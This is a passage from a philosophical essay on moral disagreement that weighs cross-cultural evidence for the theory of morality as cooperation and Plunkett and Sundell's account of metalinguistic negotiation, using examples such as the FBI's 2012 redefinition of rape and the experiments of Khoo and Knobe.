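| Respecting superiors | 133 | 0 | 58% | 0.56 |
| Bravery | 101 | 0 | 53% | 0.65 |
| Dividing disputed goods fairly | 17 | 0 | 15% | 0.14 |

The exception comes from the Chuuk, a people of Micronesia. According to one ethnographer, they admire a man who steals openly, because it shows that he isn't afraid of what others might do to him. Curry and colleagues read this as respect for property giving way to another of the seven values, the display of strength. Seven other paragraphs report that the Chuuk approve of respecting property.

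### What the figures can show

Curry and colleagues conclude that "Hume was right, and Locke was wrong," and their study is good evidence against Locke's sweeping claim. A single society that despised loyalty to relatives would have counted against the theory, and they didn't find one in 600,000 words. The low agreement between coders does little to weaken this result, because they disagreed about whether a paragraph contained a judgment but never about whether the judgment was favourable.

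The 961 out of 962 figure is less impressive than it looks because much of the approval was already in the ethnographers' vocabulary. Coders had instructions to count the mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as approval. "Loyalty" is a word of praise, and "theft" means taking something wrongfully, so an ethnographer who uses these words has almost settled how the paragraph will be coded. English also has words that condemn the same behaviour, such as "nepotism" for favouring one's relatives. Curry and colleagues included "nepotism" in their keyword search and still found nobody condemning help for relatives.

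Earlier surveys of single values produced less uniform results. One found that people considered vengeance by a victim's relatives legitimate in 90 of 168 societies, and a moral duty in 38. They apparently didn't consider it legitimate in the other 78. Curry and colleagues cite the survey as support for their theory, and it shows that approval of revenge is widespread. But they count revenge as a form of reciprocity, so it is surprising that all 151 judgments about reciprocity in their study were favourable.

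The share of societies with each value is hard to interpret too. The researchers found only one of the seven values among the Somali and one among the Khasi of India, but both peoples surely value others on the list. Ethnographers wrote down what interested them, and Curry and colleagues suggest that much of the variation reflects how thoroughly ethnographers covered each society. The correlation between the number of paragraphs on a society and the number of values found there was 0.43, which accounts for a little under a fifth of the variation. Incomplete records therefore explain some of the gaps, but perhaps not most.

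The lack of data matters more for fairness, because only nine societies had any relevant judgment. If one society in four actually condemned dividing disputed goods fairly, nine societies picked at random would still all approve of it about 8 per cent of the time (0.75⁹ ≈ 0.075). The evidence about property is much stronger, since it comes from 54 societies.

A broad heading can also hide serious disagreement. Curry and colleagues note that societies differed considerably over who could own what, including whether people could own each other. A society that keeps slaves and one that has abolished slavery can both respect property, so coders would count them as agreeing. The coding guide required only that people refrain from stealing "from your group at least", so a people who raided their neighbours could also meet the standard.

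The study did not measure how people rank the seven values or how they resolve conflicts between them, which is where much moral disagreement lies. Besides the Chuuk case, the researchers came across 18 passages where two of the values conflicted, and in nine of these the conflict was between family and group. A mother who hides her son from the army and a neighbour who reports him may both value family and country. (The philosopher David Wong, commenting on the paper, doubts that every serious conflict of this kind has a single correct solution.)

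The study also couldn't reveal much about disagreement within a society, because ethnographers usually describe what "the Maasai" or "the Bemba" think. Bloom points out that some utilitarians deny that family ties have any special moral weight, and some anarchists reject deference to superiors. Curry and colleagues reply that they looked for such views and didn't find them, so people who hold them must be outliers. That is a fair defence of a theory about humanity in general, but the philosophical problem of moral disagreement can arise between any two people, even if one of them is unusual.

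### A machine reading of 256 societies

Coding by hand is slow, so Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, used a computer to count words instead. They listed words and phrases for each value, such as "clan" for family, "give-and-take" for reciprocity and "split the difference" for fairness. They then expanded the lists with WordNet, a database of related English words, and removed mistakes, such as the synonyms for "penis" that WordNet gave for "member". For each of 9,653 paragraphs filed under "ethics", a program calculated what percentage of the words appeared on each list. The paragraphs covered 256 societies, including the original 60.

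On paragraphs that people had already coded by hand, the program correctly predicted whether a value was present about 80 per cent of the time. This figure makes the program look better than it is, because any given value is absent from most paragraphs. For the family value, for example, the human coders found approval of helping relatives in 138 of the 2,436 paragraphs. The program picked out 579, and only 110 of those were right. Always answering "no" for this value would have been correct 94 per cent of the time. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, ranged from 0.08 for fairness to 0.25 for family.

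These false alarms inflated the estimates for whole societies:

| Value | 60 societies, coded by hand | Same 60, coded by program | All 256, coded by program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 78% | 88% | 80% |
| Group | 73% | 95% | 90% |
| Reciprocity | 72% | 88% | 74% |
| Heroism | 53% | 92% | 81% |
| Deference | 58% | 92% | 84% |
| Fairness | 15% | 58% | 47% |
| Property | 90% | 85% | 78% |

The heroism figures are not strictly comparable, because the program also counted generosity. Alfano and colleagues acknowledge that the program overestimates. Because the word counts are similar, they reason that it probably overestimates by about as much in the 196 new societies as in the old ones, and that the true figures are therefore similar too. But nobody has coded the new societies by hand to check.

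The program also can't distinguish approval from disapproval, so "helping your family is good" and "helping your family is bad" get the same score. Alfano and colleagues don't think this matters much, because the earlier study had found approval 99.9 per cent of the time. Their larger study therefore relies on the earlier, smaller one for the result that most needed repeating. The larger study does add evidence that ethnographers discuss these subjects in most of the societies they describe, with only small differences between regions or between groups such as farmers and herders.

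When the researchers read some of the paragraphs themselves, they found that the Chuuk were not alone in admiring theft. Bedouin were proud of stealing an enemy's cattle, and Greek shepherds admired a man who stole animals and got away with it, even if the animals were their own. Pashtun adults encouraged children to steal from other houses and from each other, as a mark of self-reliance. The !Kung of southern Africa had healers as their heroes, and one ethnographer wrote that they "attach no value to fighting" and had no ideal of brave, aggressive masculinity.

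Alfano and colleagues think these cases show the seven values competing with each other. This explanation fits the thefts, which people admired for the courage or skill involved. It fits the !Kung less well, since the ethnographer describes a missing value, not one overridden by a stronger value. A defender of the theory could say that there are other ways to display strength, or that the !Kung had less need for the strategy, since the theory predicts a value only where people face the corresponding problem.

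Another difficulty is that reports on the same people can conflict. One ethnographer says that the Navajo of North America believe every debt must be repaid. Another says that they give help freely and have no idea of a moral obligation to return it, and recalls one Navajo who said, "Thanks, you can do it again some day." Perhaps the ethnographers knew different people or asked about different kinds of help, but a reader of only one report would get the wrong impression.

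Even expert readers can classify the same text differently. In *Seek First the Kingdom of Cooperation*, Söderholm, Nikki and colleagues (2025) had five readers with expertise in biblical studies apply the seven values to 102 passages from the Sermon on the Mount, in the original Greek. The readers found all seven values, especially reciprocity and deference, but differed substantially over which passages expressed which value. Each followed a consistent interpretation of their own, so the differences weren't due to carelessness.

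This flexibility makes counterexamples hard to identify. Jesus tells his listeners not to resist an evildoer and to turn the other cheek, which sounds like rejecting revenge. A critic could count the passage against Curry's theory, but a supporter could count it as approval of giving way, which is also on the list. Unless the researchers set a rule for such cases in advance, almost any moral teaching that opposes one of the seven values can count as support for another.

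### Asking people directly

With a questionnaire, researchers can ask people about their moral views directly instead of relying on an ethnographer's account. Curry, Chesters and Van Lissa (2019) wrote one with two parts, presented in *Mapping morality with a compass*. In the first part, people rate how relevant various considerations are when they decide whether an act is right or wrong, such as whether someone kept something that didn't belong to them. In the second, they say whether they agree with statements such as "You should always put the interests of your family first". In the first of four studies, 1,392 British adults answered on a scale from 0 to 100.

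On average, these people considered all seven kinds of cooperation somewhat to very relevant to morality. The researchers also tested whether the seven are distinct. If they are, someone who rates one question about family highly should tend to rate the other family questions highly, but not necessarily those about property. Curry and colleagues report that the answers fell into seven groups. They also found that answers to an older questionnaire, based on moral foundations theory, did not fit that theory's five groups (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity).

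The support was uneven. *Validation of Morality as Cooperation Questionnaire in Turkey* (2021) reports that in the original research, the seven-part structure fitted the answers about relevance, but not the answers about agreement or the two sets combined. Nejat and Hazrati (2025), in *Morality-as-Cooperation Theory in Iran*, tested a Persian translation and found that the relevance questions were reliable, in the sense that people answered questions about the same value similarly.

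Agreement about what is morally relevant is much weaker than agreement about what is right or wrong. Two people can both give the highest rating to the question about keeping what belongs to someone else, even if one thinks that taxation is theft and the other thinks that refusing to pay tax is theft. Even a perfect result on the relevance questions would show only that people recognise the same topics as moral ones. That is useful to Klenk, who needs people who disagree to have a shared topic, but it doesn't show that they want the same outcome.

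### Morals that seem unrelated to cooperation

Bloom objects that morality could be about more than cooperation even if everyone approves of cooperation, and gives three examples. People everywhere seem to care what happens to the bodies of the dead. No culture is indifferent to sexual behaviour, and people who are outraged at a man for having sex with a pig are not objecting that he cooperates badly. And anyone who walks up to a stranger and punches them in the face will be condemned in any community. Bloom suspects that the wrongness of hitting is more central to morality than respect for property or admiration for courage.

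Curry and colleagues' strongest reply concerns hitting. People condemn an unprovoked punch but often approve of punishment and self-defence, so the harm alone doesn't determine the verdict. On their account, the verdict depends on whether the blow promotes or undermines cooperation. They add that harm in a purely competitive contest should seem morally neutral, and quote the saying that all is fair in love and war. But many people think it wrong to kill prisoners of war. The theory would have to explain this by some interest that the enemies share, such as each side wanting its own prisoners back alive.

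They answer that corpses can spread disease, so careless disposal puts other people at risk. This would explain why people bury the dead quickly, but not why they bury them respectfully, or why it would seem wrong to play football with a clean skull.

Curry and colleagues concede that their theory is undeveloped on sex, and propose that sexual morality consists of solutions to problems of cooperation about sex. Some of their suggestions are natural enough, such as that infidelity breaks an agreement, and that monogamy shares out partners more equally, so men have less reason to fight over them. Others are strained, such as that people look down on masturbation and bestiality in men because these imply that the man can't attract a mate. Even if that were true, failing to attract a mate doesn't let anyone down, and an explanation this loose could cover nearly anything people disapprove of.

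There is also some evidence that people's views on sexual morality depend more on their country than their other moral views do. Curry and colleagues summarise an analysis by Jason Weeden and Robert Kurzban of survey answers from about 90 countries. Nationality accounted for 9 per cent of the variation in views on matters such as lying, but 22 per cent on matters such as homosexuality. This suggests that the values the theory explains best aren't the ones people disagree about most, unless problems of sexual cooperation vary more from country to country than problems of honesty do, which nobody has shown.

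Kurzban and Kristopher Smith, in another comment on the 60-society paper, argue that many moral rules have nothing to do with cooperation and that some do great harm. One example is the Indian prohibition on killing cows, which they say has led to overgrazing and starvation among people and cattle. Another is the ban on selling kidneys, which they say prevents a deal that could benefit both buyer and seller. They think evidence can resolve the usual worries about kidney sales, such as pressure on the poor, but not the conviction that the human body is sacred. They add that people choose whichever rule of fairness benefits themselves.

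Curry and colleagues doubt that the cow is a real exception. Many Hindus speak of the cow as a mother, and protecting cows may also express gratitude or mark membership of a group. As for the harm, they reply that moral rules are strategies for cooperation, which can have bad side effects and are likely to fail in new situations, such as organ transplants, that people did not evolve to deal with. They say the test is whether moral rules go wrong in the ways one would expect of cooperative strategies. This is reasonable, but it weakens the theory's predictions, because a harmful rule no longer counts against the theory unless someone can say in advance which failures to expect.

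Smith and Kurzban's most telling example is a thought experiment in which someone can save five people by killing one. Most people consider the killing wrong, even though saving five lives would seem to be the larger gain. In one experiment, people said they would be more willing to kill one sibling to save five siblings than to kill one stranger to save five strangers, but they judged the two acts equally wrong. So their moral judgment opposed an act that the impulse to help family favored.

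Curry and colleagues answer that people follow rules and don't calculate total benefits. That is surely right about most people, but it is hard to reconcile with their account of the bank robbers, in which people judge an act by whether it serves some larger form of cooperation. People who follow fixed rules will sometimes condemn acts that serve the larger cooperation, and the theory needs to predict when.

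The 60-society study couldn't show how much of morality lies outside the seven values, because the coders looked only for those seven. The researchers did notice other subjects as they read, including hard work, truthfulness, chastity, hospitality, gossip, some kinds of purity, and what gods, spirits and ancestors expect of people. They leave open whether the theory can explain these subjects. It looks more promising for truthfulness and hospitality than for duties to the gods.

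Researchers can avoid this limitation by starting with the moral rules and sorting them afterwards. *Using AI to identify moral categories in ancient taboo lists* (2025) describes such an attempt, prompted by doubts that existing theories cover the full range of moral concerns in non-Western societies. AI models derived general categories from lists of acts that bring divine punishment, taken from ancient Mesopotamia, Egypt and Israel and from recent ethnography. Human volunteers and other AI models then tested these categories alongside those of existing theories. The new categories did well enough to show that the method is workable. However, such lists are bound to contain many religious offences, so researchers can't use them to determine how large a part these offences play in morality as a whole.

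Curry's theory and moral foundations theory disagree mainly about purity. Curry predicts that purity won't form a separate part of morality, since coughing over people affects others but avoiding rotten fruit doesn't. In *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, Atari, Haidt and colleagues have since revised the older questionnaire that did badly in Curry's comparison, and they kept purity as a separate category. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Morality* describes a continuing debate about acts that seem to harm nobody, such as eating a forbidden food or privately thinking ill of someone. The Sermon on the Mount condemns a man for looking at a woman with lust. Such private thoughts could affect cooperation by leading to actions, but many believers would say that the thought is a sin even if no action follows.

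### Evidence about moral words

Klenk's claim is about what moral language is for, and these studies provide only indirect evidence about that. English-speaking ethnographers wrote nearly all the words in them. The problem is clearest in the keyword search. To find paragraphs about reciprocity, for instance, Curry and colleagues searched for texts that contained both a moral term, such as "duty", "virtue" or "blame", and a term such as "cheat", "revenge" or "return favor". Because this search discards texts that lack either kind of term, it can't show how often people use moral words for something other than cooperation.

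A better test would take a moral word from the local language and record everything people apply it to. Alfano and colleagues quote one ethnographer who did something like this with the word *igege*, used by the Orokaiva of New Guinea. He translated it as "moral law" or "moral prohibition", and his examples of what was forbidden were stealing a man's vegetables, canoes or spears, usurping his fishing rights, and taking his dog to hunt. These prohibitions all protect possessions, as the theory would predict. But this is only one word, and the ethnographer chose the examples.

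Curry and colleagues come closest to a claim about language when they answer Bloom's complaint that they don't explain why morality feels objective. They say a person acting alone can follow their own preferences, but someone who needs others to join in has to appeal to something that holds for everyone. So people who want to cooperate try to build a consensus on the problem and how to solve it. This resembles what Klenk needs, but Curry and colleagues offer it as a hypothesis and don't test it with their data.

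The evidence therefore gives fair support to Barkhausen's modest claim that helping people cooperate is a major function of moral language, since people in very different societies approve of conduct that makes cooperation possible and presumably use moral words to say so. It doesn't support the stronger claim that this is the only function, and it contains almost nothing about how people use moral words when they disagree. If Hare's cannibals had been in the sample, a coder would probably have recorded their praise for fierce warriors as approval of bravery, and might have given the missionary's compatriots the same code for admiring their soldiers. The two peoples would then have counted as sharing a value, and their argument about scalps wouldn't have appeared in the results.

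## How a dispute over a word can be a real disagreement

Klenk's other hypothesis, concepts as tools, holds that when people disagree, they often argue about which concept a word should express, because using the word has practical effects. A concept here is a component of thought, roughly the mental counterpart of a word, and different people can use the same word to express different concepts. The main source for the hypothesis is Plunkett and Sundell's *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms* (2013). Plunkett and Sundell agree with Hare that the missionary and the cannibals disagree, but deny that both sides must therefore mean the same thing by "good".

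### What disagreement requires

Plunkett and Sundell, like Elliott and Isserow, distinguish a dispute, which is an exchange of words, from the disagreement it seems to express. But they define disagreement more broadly, as a conflict between what people accept, whether or not those people ever talk to each other. For example, the American philosopher David Lewis disagreed with Hegel about how to do philosophy, though Hegel died more than a century before Lewis was born. People can also disagree with their own past selves.

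Plunkett and Sundell count conflicts between plans or desires as disagreements, along with conflicts between beliefs. On their definition, a couple disagree if one partner plans to spend their joint savings on a house and the other plans to spend them on a boat, even if they share every belief about houses and boats.

Plunkett and Sundell argue that two people can really disagree even when their literal claims don't conflict, because people communicate more than their sentences literally say. Many philosophers have assumed that real disagreement requires conflicting literal claims, and have inferred that people who disagree must mean the same by their words. Plunkett and Sundell do accept that people whose literal claims conflict very probably mean the same by their words.

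For example, Sonya's remark about the wind was literally compatible with Kano's claim that the match would begin soon, but it conveyed that he was wrong.

According to the verbal-dispute premise of the semantic challenge, people who mean different things by a word can't be in disagreement. Sonya and Kano's exchange doesn't refute this premise, because they meant the same things by their words. To refute it, Plunkett and Sundell need a case where the meanings differ too.

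### Setting a standard with "tall" and "spicy"

They begin with an example from the linguist Chris Barker. "Tall" means roughly "taller than the standard that applies here". Someone who knows the standard can learn about a man's height when told that he is tall. But the same sentence can also teach someone about the standard. A foreign visitor at a party, who can see the physicist Richard Feynman across the room, asks what counts as tall in this country. The host answers, "Well, around here, Feynman is tall." This literally means that Feynman's height exceeds the local standard. Since the visitor can already see how tall Feynman is, they learn that the standard is no higher than that.

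If another guest objects that Feynman is not tall, the host and the guest disagree about how people in that country use the word "tall". They could settle the matter by asking around.

In the next example, two cooks, Oscar and Callie, taste the chili they are making for a party. Oscar says it is spicy, and Callie says it isn't. They agree about how it tastes, and there is no settled standard for how hot the dish must be to count as spicy. Oscar's sentence literally means that the chili is hotter than his threshold, and Callie's means that it falls short of hers. Both can be true if her threshold is higher. They disagree because each is also conveying a view about how to use the word. Oscar is urging that they use "spicy" in a way that covers this chili, and Callie is urging that they don't. They care because cooks usually stop adding spice once they have agreed to call a dish spicy.

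Plunkett and Sundell's *Varieties of Metalinguistic Negotiation* (2023) distinguishes descriptive metalinguistic disputes, which are about how people do use a word, from normative ones, which are about how people should use it and are also called metalinguistic negotiations. The argument about Feynman is descriptive, and the argument about the chili is normative. In both, the speakers *use* the word instead of mentioning it. Oscar, for example, says "That chili is spicy" and not "We should apply the word 'spicy' to that chili." A survey would settle a descriptive dispute but needn't settle a normative one, because Callie could accept that most cooks would call the chili spicy and still want a higher standard in her own kitchen.

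### Whether a racehorse can be an athlete

Everyone knows that two cooks can apply different standards for "spicy", but Plunkett and Sundell's next example involves a word whose meaning seems more fixed. The philosopher Peter Ludlow once heard a heated debate on sports radio about whether a list of the greatest athletes of the twentieth century should include Secretariat, a racehorse. We can assume that both speakers know how fast and strong Secretariat was and which races he won. One regularly applies "athlete" to animals, and the other never does, whatever the animal has achieved.

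This pattern is some evidence that the two speakers mean different things by "athlete". Perhaps the first means "creature that excels in physical contests" and the second means "human being who excels in physical contests". If so, the first speaker's "Secretariat is an athlete" and the second's "Secretariat is not an athlete" are both literally true. But the speakers also convey opposing views about whether "athlete" should express a concept that includes horses.

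Plunkett and Sundell distinguish the topic of an argument from the reason people are having it. In their example, a couple, Martha and George, argue about whether Subarus are good cars. They are arguing because they have to choose a car, but the topic is the quality of Subarus. In the same way, the topic on the radio can be how to use "athlete", even if the speakers are arguing because they disagree about whether horses deserve that kind of honour. Klenk's reply depends on this distinction, since he thinks that people argue about moral words for the sake of something other than words.

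Plunkett and Sundell leave open exactly how a listener picks up a claim that nobody has stated. Mankowitz, in *How to have a metalinguistic dispute*, proposes that listeners use the kind of reasoning the philosopher Paul Grice described. They assume that the speaker is trying to be cooperative and ask what the speaker must have in mind. On the radio, one speaker might reason, "You know that I know Secretariat's record, so you can't be trying to inform me about the horse. You must be talking about what counts as an athlete." If this is right, metalinguistic negotiation needs no special mechanism, because people reason this way whenever they take a hint.

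Such disputes are easy to find. Plunkett and Sundell give the examples of arguments about whether Missouri is in the Midwest, whether Pluto is a planet and whether the American campaign against drugs is a war. Rudolph (2023), in *Contested Metalinguistic Negotiation*, adds arguments about whether someone has been "canceled". In each case, people can agree on all the relevant facts and still argue.

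Some of these arguments may have no right answer, but others do. In a biology class, a botanist says that a tomato is a fruit and a chef denies it. The chef's concept suits cooking, but Plunkett and Sundell think the botanist's is objectively better for biology, because the things it groups together share natural similarities, not only ones that matter to us. A realist can therefore treat a dispute as being about how to use a word and still hold that one side is mistaken.

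### From "athlete" to "right" and "wrong"

Plunkett and Sundell return to Moral Twin Earth for a moral example. They suppose that Bob, from Earth, uses "morally right" to mean something like "producing the most happiness overall", and that Chris, from the twin planet, uses it to mean something like "in accord with the categorical imperative", Immanuel Kant's principle that one should act only on rules one could will everyone to follow. Bob says that lying to make people happy is often morally right, and Chris says that it never is.

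Taken literally, Bob's claim is that such lies often produce the most happiness, and Chris's is that they always violate Kant's principle. Both may be true. But on both planets, people use whatever concept "morally right" expresses to decide how to treat others and what to hold them responsible for. By using the phrase as they do, Bob conveys that the concept of producing the most happiness should have this role, and Chris conveys that the Kantian concept should. People can't give both concepts this role, because they lead to opposite conclusions about lying.

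One might object that Bob and Chris would have disagreed even if they had never met and so had no common language to argue about. Plunkett and Sundell reply that each already had a view about which concept should guide people's conduct, and these views conflicted. Once Bob and Chris meet, they also disagree about which concept to attach to the words "morally right".

The same analysis could apply to Jane and Eric, who disagree about eating meat. Suppose Jane calls an act wrong if it causes needless suffering to any creature, while Eric calls an act wrong only if it harms people. Jane's "Eating meat is wrong" and Eric's denial could then both be literally true. They would still disagree about which concept should determine what people feel guilty about, what they blame each other for and what they eat.

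It is hard to know whether this describes Jane and Eric correctly. They may mean the same thing by "wrong", with one of them mistaken about what is wrong. Plunkett and Sundell claim only that the metalinguistic analysis is plausible enough that one can't infer a shared meaning from disagreement alone. They don't claim to rule out a shared meaning, even for Bob and Chris. They also accept that people resist the analysis most when it is applied to the most basic evaluative words, such as "good" and "ought". That matters to Klenk, who has to answer a challenge that began with "good".

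In 1938 the American philosopher Charles Stevenson had already described how people argue about moral matters by adjusting the meanings of words. In what he called a "persuasive definition", a speaker tries to change what a word applies to while keeping its emotional force. But Stevenson was a non-cognitivist who thought that moral words express feelings as part of their meaning. Plunkett and Sundell don't assume this, so a realist can use their account without first giving up realism.

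### How the FBI redefined rape

Some words, such as "torture" and "rape", keep the same role in law, blame or public policy whichever concept they express. Whoever decides what such a word covers therefore also decides some of the consequences.

The FBI, the main US federal police agency, collects crime reports from police departments and publishes national totals. From 1927 it defined rape as "the carnal knowledge of a female, forcibly and against her will". According to the U.S. Department of Justice's January 2012 press release, *Attorney General Eric Holder Announces Revisions to the Uniform Crime Report's Definition*, this excluded male victims, oral and anal rape, rape with an object and rape without force. The new definition covers penetrating someone's vagina or anus with any object or body part, or their mouth with a sex organ, without their consent. It includes victims who can't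 consent because of their age or because they are drunk or drugged, and it doesn't require the victim to have resisted.

The change in the FBI's definition of rape affected the national count but left criminal law and prosecutions as they were. As Susan Carbon explains in *An Updated Definition of Rape*, most states already had broader laws against rape, but their police could report to the FBI only the cases that fitted the narrow definition. Carbon, who directed the Justice Department's Office on Violence Against Women, describes the FBI's figures as the national "report card" on serious crime and says that they shape how the country sees crime.

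Campaigners thought this was worth years of effort. Legal Momentum (2012), a women's rights organisation, describes the new definition as the result of a ten-year campaign. The Women's Media Center's *U.S. Redefines Rape, Updating an 80-Year-Old Characterization of the Crime* reports that it came after a viral campaign called "rape is rape". No one could deny that slogan if it were taken literally. It makes a point only by conveying that people should use the word for acts that the old definition excluded. The slogan is therefore like "Secretariat is an athlete", whereas the FBI's decision was an open choice between definitions. Plunkett and Sundell recognise both ways of pursuing such a disagreement.

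The FBI began collecting figures under the new definition in January 2013. The FBI's *Rape addendum* to that year's crime report counted the same incidents under both the old and new definitions to estimate the effect of the change.

| Incidents reported in 2013 | Old definition | New definition |
|---|---|---|
| Rape of females | 26,994 | 26,994 |
| Rape of males | – | 611 |
| Oral or anal intercourse without consent | – | 7,602 |
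| Sexual assault with an object | – | 3,043 |
| Total | 26,994 | 38,250 |

Under the new definition, the same set of events includes 41.7 per cent more rapes. The data came from an unrepresentative third, roughly, of the police agencies that report to the FBI, so the percentage is only a rough guide to the whole country. Vice's *One violent crime in the US keeps trending up while others drop* gives the FBI's national estimates as 85,141 rapes in 2012 under the old definition and more than 113,000 in 2013 under the new one, a rise of about a third. The FBI warned readers not to assume that such a rise meant more violence. Scott Berkowitz, of an organisation that supports survivors of sexual violence, likewise said that "the reality of rape hasn't changed" in NPR's *With Expanded Definition, Rape Is Reported More Often* (2014).

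The FBI also kept figures under the old definition so that law enforcement agencies could follow trends consistently. The Illinois State Police's *Updated Rape Information on the CDE* (2024) relays an FBI notice that the bureau's public data site had mistakenly added the old and new counts together. For 2023, the site showed 198,687 rapes, when the correct figure under the new definition was 120,437. The FBI changed the site in November 2024.

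The case is good evidence that people can have strong reasons to care about what a word covers, even when they agree about what happened. But it differs from most moral disputes because the FBI had the authority to choose a definition for its own statistics, whereas nobody has such authority over "wrong". Anyone who wants people to use that word differently has to persuade them, and Plunkett and Sundell explain why it often makes sense to do this by using the word instead of proposing a definition. The two speakers on sports radio could avoid confusion by replacing "athlete" with two new words, one that includes horses and one that doesn't. But listeners admire athletes and wouldn't associate a new word with that admiration, so a speaker who wants them to honour Secretariat has good reason to keep the old one.

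### When the speakers don't expect to agree

Davies's *Identity Display* describes disputes over words that let people show what kind of person they are, even if they don't expect to convince each other. For example, some purist fans of industrial music refuse to apply the label to the band Nine Inch Nails. If someone calls the band "industrial", the purists know at once that the speaker isn't one of them. A long argument about the label gives the purists many chances to show that they belong. Davies also suggests that one person may deny that a late-night kebab is "tasty" partly to seem healthy, while another calls it tasty partly to seem easy-going.

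Davies also cites an experiment by the psychologist Solomon Asch that connects how people interpret words with their group loyalties. Asch showed people a sentence that said there had always been two distinct classes, those with property and those without. People viewed it less favourably when they thought Karl Marx had written it than when they learned that the author was John Adams, the second American president. Asch thought this was because they understood it as a call to revolution when they attributed it to Marx, but not when they attributed it to Adams. Later researchers got a similar result with other sentences. These experiments are about how people interpret sentences, so they only indirectly support the claim that people choose how to use words to display an identity.

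According to Davies, metalinguistic negotiation aims at consensus because something practical depends on the outcome, whereas an argument that displays identity can succeed even if everyone knows that it will never end. People may display their identity without intending to, and the display tends to fail if others notice that they are trying to make an impression. Davies expects most real disputes to combine the two motives. A purist directing a friend to the Nine Inch Nails records might have to say that they are in the industrial section.

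In 2023 Plunkett and Sundell listed displaying one's identity as a motive for metalinguistic negotiation, along with winning an election, intimidating an opponent and having fun arguing about whether a hot dog is a sandwich. They say they never meant "negotiation" to imply that the parties want to agree. So their disagreement with Davies is partly about how to use the term "metalinguistic negotiation", and much less about what people do.

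Besides motive, Plunkett and Sundell classify negotiations by audience, scope and the kind of claim that people make about the word. Speakers on sports radio may care more about convincing listeners than convincing each other, whereas two people writing a menu together have only each other to convince. The scope can be narrow, as when an estate agent and a couple settle what counts as a "walkable" neighbourhood for one house search, or broad, as when a political theorist wants everyone to change how they use "democracy".

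The kind of claim people make about how to use a word matters most for the argument about disagreement, because it affects whether they really disagree. One person may think that a use of a word is morally best, and another that a different use is best for gaining knowledge. Both might be right, and Plunkett and Sundell accept that they may then have no real disagreement. So on the metalinguistic analysis, people who apply a word differently disagree only if they give conflicting answers to the *same* question about how to use it.

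### Whether the dispute is about what a word really means

Carbon, one of the officials who announced the new definition of rape, wrote that the old figures were "inaccurate", as though the old definition was not just less useful but had failed to capture what rape is. Rast (2017), in *Metalinguistic Value Disagreement*, thinks that speakers in such disputes are usually trying to get something right about the world, and that Plunkett and Sundell put too much weight on a word's social role.

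Rast's main objection is that they reverse the order of justification. We punish an act because it is rape, rather than classifying it as rape because we want to punish it. (Rast's own example is torture.) Even in a society that never punished rape, people could ask whether a particular act was rape. Rast also argues that if each side simply promotes the definition that will produce the results it wants, they are still talking past each other.

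This last step does not follow if conflicting desires can amount to a disagreement, as Plunkett and Sundell's definition allows. They also accept that facts about the world can make one use of a word better than another, as in the tomato example. But Rast is right that a campaigner who said only "We should call this rape because it will raise the figures" would have given a poor argument. The campaigners gave a better argument, that the excluded acts resemble the included ones in the ways that matter.

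Rast proposes that words like these have two kinds of meaning. The core meaning is a rough understanding that all competent speakers share, mainly so that they can communicate and coordinate. A person who asks the time to catch a train doesn't need a theory of what time is. The "noumenal" meaning, as Rast calls it, is what a word really means, the aspect of reality that speakers hope to capture with it. "Atom" once had the noumenal meaning "smallest indivisible building block of matter". When physicists discovered that atoms can be split, people had to revise this meaning, but they had still been talking about something before then, because the core meaning was enough to pick out the subject.

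On this account, people who disagree about what is good share the core meaning of "good" and dispute what goodness really is. This gives realists a common subject for moral disputes. It also connects the shared part of a moral word's meaning with coordination, much as Barkhausen does. But Rast admits that the way people talk doesn't prove that a word refers to anything. Chemists once argued about the nature of phlogiston, a substance they thought burning things gave off, but it didn't exist. A critic of realism could accept Rast's whole account of moral disputes and say that goodness doesn't exist either.

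## Whether moral disputes are really about words

On Plunkett and Sundell's analysis, the immediate subject of Jane and Eric's argument may be how to use the word "wrong". Few people who argue about meat would accept that description. Rast agrees with ordinary speakers that they are arguing about the world.

### What speakers think they are arguing about

Jane would say that she is arguing about animals. Plunkett and Sundell's *Metalinguistic Negotiation and Speaker Error* (2021) grants that speakers might "quite strongly resist" the idea that their debate is about language. The philosopher Herman Cappelen objects that the analysis gives an implausible account of what speakers care about and what they would accept as settling the dispute. Suppose all Jane's friends agreed to use "wrong" only for harm to people. She would still want them to stop eating meat, even though an argument about the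 word would be over and she would have lost it.

Plunkett and Sundell reply in *Metalinguistic Negotiation and Matters of Language* that the disagreement people immediately express needn't be the only one they have, or the one they care about most. Jane can be right that animals are what matters to her, even if her sentence immediately conveys a view about how to use "wrong".

People also often can't explain how their own remarks work. Someone who says that John ate some of the cookies conveys that he left a few, although the sentence would be literally true if he had eaten them all, and most speakers can't say how they convey this. Other speakers have a reason to misdescribe what they are doing. Plunkett and Sundell think that judges often present arguments about what the law should be as arguments about what it is, because many people believe that judges should never make law. Schroeter,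 Schroeter and Toh, in *The Limits of Metalinguistic Negotiation*, suspect that this is much rarer than Plunkett and Sundell suppose.

So Jane's denial doesn't refute the linguistic reading. But if speakers can be this wrong about their own arguments, anyone who wants to show that a particular dispute is about a word needs some other evidence.

### Asking whether someone must be mistaken

Khoo and Knobe (2018), in *Moral disagreement and moral semantics*, tested how ordinary people understand moral disputes. In their story, a man called Dylan buys an expensive knife and tests it by stabbing a random passer-by. Sam says that Dylan did nothing morally wrong. Jim, who is listening in, says that Dylan did do something morally wrong.

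In the first experiment, 248 people each read one of three versions, in which the other speaker was Sam, from Jim's own culture, a member of an Amazonian tribe, or an extraterrestrial. On a scale from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree), some participants rated the statement that at least one of the two judgments must be incorrect, and others rated the statement that it was appropriate for Jim to reject the claim by saying "No". A second experiment, with 521 people, replaced the question about saying "No" with a direct one about whether the two speakers disagree.

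| Who defends Dylan | Experiment 1: "No" is appropriate | Experiment 1: one must be incorrect | Experiment 2: they disagree | Experiment 2: one must be incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone from Jim's culture | 5.6 | 5.1 | 6.0 | 5.4 |
| Member of an Amazonian tribe | 5.0 | 4.4 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Extraterrestrial | 5.4 | 3.8 | 5.8 | 4.2 |

People saw a disagreement in every version, but the more unfamiliar Dylan's defender was, the less sure they were that anyone had to be mistaken. The gap between answers to the two questions was statistically significant only for the extraterrestrial in the first experiment, but for all three versions in the larger second experiment.

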